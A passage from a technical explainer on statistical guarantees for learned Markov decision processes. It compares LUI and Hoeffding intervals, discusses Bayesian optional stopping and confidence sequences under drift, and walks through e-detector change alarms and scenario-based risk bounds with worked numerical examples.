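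The comparison with Hoeffding intervals is also inexact. Suilen and colleagues centred these intervals on a MAP estimate with a fairly strong prior, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency. For an action with two outcomes, their estimate after k successes in n trials is (k + 9)/(n + 18). The slack in the intervals probably makes up for the difference between this estimate and the observed frequency.

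Schnitzer and colleagues suggest a safer division of labour. They use LUI as one of several ways to find a policy, but certify the policy with Hoeffding-type intervals on separate data. (The prior strength printed for their version of LUI is 0. Taken literally, this would shrink each interval to the single point k/N after the first batch.)

Confidence sequences don't require separate data, because their guarantee covers every policy at once. A tool could therefore choose the policy with LUI, then use confidence sequences to compute the worst-case performance it reports.

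### Do Bayesian conclusions need a correction for stopping?

LUI is a Bayesian method, and many Bayesians hold that optional stopping needs no correction. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage argued in 1963 that the rule for ending data collection is irrelevant to interpreting the data, because Bayes' rule uses the data only through the likelihood. For a given sequence of 1,000 outcomes with 400 successes, the likelihood of each value of p is the same whether the analyst planned 1,000 trials or stopped because the result looked good. The posterior is therefore the same too.

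This argument gives a guarantee if the prior is correct. Suppose a factory makes robots whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An analyst with a uniform prior tests each robot until there is a 95 per cent posterior probability that its success probability is above 0.5. Among the robots that pass, at least 95 per cent are expected to have a success probability above 0.5, even though the analyst checked after every trial.

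By the law of the iterated logarithm, a single robot whose success probability is exactly 0.5 will eventually pass if the analyst keeps testing, so the analyst is certain to make an error. Both results are correct. The factory produces few such borderline robots, so they hardly affect the average.

The disagreement is therefore about which guarantee the user needs. A guarantee that holds on average over a population is useful to someone who inspects many similar systems and knows how they vary. A verifier usually has one system and no known population, so a guarantee that holds for every possible true probability suits them better. The confidence set based on the ratio of posterior to prior gives this guarantee within a Bayesian calculation.

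On either view, the LUI interval is too narrow to be a 95 per cent interval. After 400 successes in 1,000 trials, an analyst with a uniform prior would assign a probability of only about 25 per cent to the interval from 0.396 to 0.406, which is close to the 23 per cent in the table.

### What does a confidence sequence mean after a change?

So far, we have assumed that each transition has a constant probability. In practice, the probability can change, for example when a robot's gripper wears out or an operator updates the robot's software. A confidence sequence then covers only the average probability over all trials to date.

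Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.9 for 10,000 trials and with probability 0.5 for the next 1,000. The overall success rate is then about 0.864, and the stitched interval with δ = 0.05 runs from about 0.84 to 0.88. This interval is correct for the average, but an analyst who reads it as the robot's current success probability would greatly overestimate its reliability.

The analyst would not be alerted until about 1,150 trials after the drop, when the intervals no longer have any value in common. It takes this long because the 10,000 trials from before the drop still dominate the average.

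### Letting old data fade

Suilen and colleagues adapt LUI to changing systems by capping the prior strengths. Once a strength reaches its cap, further trials no longer increase it, so each new batch reduces the weight of all earlier data.

Suppose both strengths have a cap of 1,000 and the tool updates after every 100 trials. Each update gives the old bound a weight of 10/11 and the new frequency a weight of 1/11. After the drop from 0.9 to 0.5, the interval comes within 0.05 of the new probability after about 2,200 trials. Without the cap, this would take about 70,000 trials.

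Suilen and colleagues tested the cap on Chain. One action moves forward with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.05, and they swapped these probabilities after a certain number of simulated paths. The best policy before the swap needs about 69 steps on average to reach the end, but the same policy would need more than 10³⁷ steps afterwards.

They made the swap after 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 paths and tried three caps. LUI was the only method that found the best policy both before and after the swap, and lower caps made it adapt faster. They applied similar caps to the MAP estimates and UCRL2, but left out the Hoeffding version because its guarantee has no meaning once the distribution changes.

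Exploration also needed some randomness. In the main version of this experiment, the tool followed its optimistic policy 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random among the other actions. Without these random choices, a tool may never detect that an action it has rejected is now the best one.

The cap helps the policy adapt but provides no error guarantee. For an action with two outcomes, every update narrows the interval, even after the strength has stopped growing. With a cap of 1,000 and batches of 100, the width falls by about 9 per cent per update, towards zero. The estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 0.011 for a probability of 0.5, because it depends mainly on recent trials. A capped LUI interval can therefore become so narrow that it almost never contains the current probability, even if the system is stable.

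### Raising an alarm when the system changes

A tool can warn the analyst that the old guarantee may no longer apply, instead of adapting silently. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build such an alarm from e-processes. An e-process tests a hypothesis from the first trial onwards, but a change can happen at any time, so they start a new e-process at every trial and add up the values of all the e-processes.

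Suppose the analyst wants to know when an action's success probability falls below 0.9, and expects a drop to about 0.5. A success multiplies the wealth by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the success probability is 0.9 or higher, the expected multiplier is at most 1. With L as the multiplier for the latest trial, the total wealth is

Mₙ = L × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

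The added 1 is the new gambler's initial money. The tool raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, for some α that the analyst chooses. If there has been no change, the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/α trials. The proof is short:

1. Each gambler's expected wealth is at most 1, and one new gambler starts at each trial. The expected total at any stopping time is therefore at most the expected number of trials.
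2. At the alarm, the total is at least 1/α.
3. The expected number of trials before a false alarm is therefore at least 1/α.

With α = 0.0001, false alarms occur on average no more than once in 10,000 trials. While the action keeps succeeding, M stays near 1.25. One failure then raises it to about 11, two in a row to about 61, and six in a row to about 39,000, which triggers the alarm. If the success probability drops to 0.5, M grows by a factor of about 5/3 per trial and reaches the alarm threshold of 10,000 after roughly 18 trials. The earlier method, which waits until the intervals have no value in common, took about 1,150 trials.

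This α has a different meaning from the error budget δ. An alarm that runs for long enough will usually go off by mistake at some point, even if the average wait is long. For a run of at most N trials, the same proof limits the chance of a false alarm to αN. With α = 0.0001, this limit is 10 per cent for 1,000 trials, but it reaches 100 per cent for 10,000 trials and is then useless.

To limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, an analyst can give the gamblers smaller initial amounts that add up to at most 1. Shin and colleagues show that this works but makes detection slower the later the change occurs. For example, the gambler who starts at trial j could receive 6/(π²j²), as in a divided error budget. With these amounts and a limit of 5 per cent, detecting the drop to 0.5 takes about 43 trials if the drop comes after 10,000 trials, and about 61 if it comes after a million.

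The probability before the change can vary and need not be known exactly. In the example, it only has to stay at 0.9 or above. The analyst can also average detectors for drops of different sizes, and the average has the same false-alarm guarantee.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated this flexibility on the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that the difference never exceeds 80 points and that its average was initially −1 or lower. With α = 0.001, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

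To monitor a whole MDP, the tool can run one detector for each state-action pair and update it only when the tool tries that pair. Only one gambler starts at each step of the system, so the same proof applies to the sum of all the detectors' values. With α = 0.0001, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 steps of the whole system, regardless of the number of state-action pairs.

However, the analyst must specify what counts as unchanged. If that definition comes from a learned interval, the detector should use only later trials, and its guarantee fails if the interval was wrong from the start. Small changes also take much longer to detect: a drop from 0.9 to 0.88 takes about 4,400 trials at α = 0.0001, even if the bets are set for exactly 0.88. Until the alarm goes off, the tool keeps reporting bounds that may no longer hold.

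After an alarm, the analyst can discard the old data and start new confidence sequences, which are valid if the system is stable again. If the analyst wants one guarantee for the system's entire lifetime, each restart needs its own share of δ.

### Changes that never stop

Some systems vary from one use to the next without a lasting change, such as a drone that encounters different wind every day. Schnitzer and colleagues treat each day's conditions as a random draw from a fixed but unknown distribution. They learn an interval MDP for each of N sampled environments, compute the policy's worst-case performance in each, and report the lowest result. They then bound the risk, the probability that the policy does worse than this in a new environment.

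If the results for the individual environments were certain to be correct, the risk bound ε at confidence 1 − η would satisfy

(1 − ε)^N = η.

With 200 environments and η = 0.01, this gives a risk of at most about 2.3 per cent. The full theorem also allows for errors in the learned intervals. In the drone experiment, the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal safely was 0.71, with a risk bound of 2.7 per cent and a measured risk of only about 0.3 per cent. The user can ignore the worst few environments to obtain a higher performance guarantee, but ignoring ten raises the risk bound to 7.5 per cent. The guarantee does not cover a lasting trend, such as a climate that becomes windier every year.

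*Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information* (2026) studies an agent that only occasionally updates its model of a system that drifts over time. It bounds the agent's regret, which is the performance lost compared with the best policies for the changing system. Part of this loss comes from estimation and planning errors at the updates. The rest builds up between updates, while the agent relies on old information, and depends on how long the gaps are and how fast the system changes. A regret bound limits the average loss from an outdated model, but does not give the probability that a particular safety bound is false.

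An analyst can keep an error guarantee under drift by assuming a maximum speed of change. Suppose a transition's probability changes by at most 0.00001 per trial. Its average over the last W trials then differs from its current value by at most about 0.000005 × W. If the trials are independent, adding this bound to the Hoeffding half-width for W trials gives a valid interval for the current probability at a single planned check.

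With δ = 0.05, the narrowest such interval uses about the last 2,600 trials and has a half-width of about 0.04. Collecting more data does not narrow it further, because including older trials adds more possible drift than it removes in chance error. If the check is repeated, each check needs a smaller error probability, as in a stable system, so the intervals are wider.
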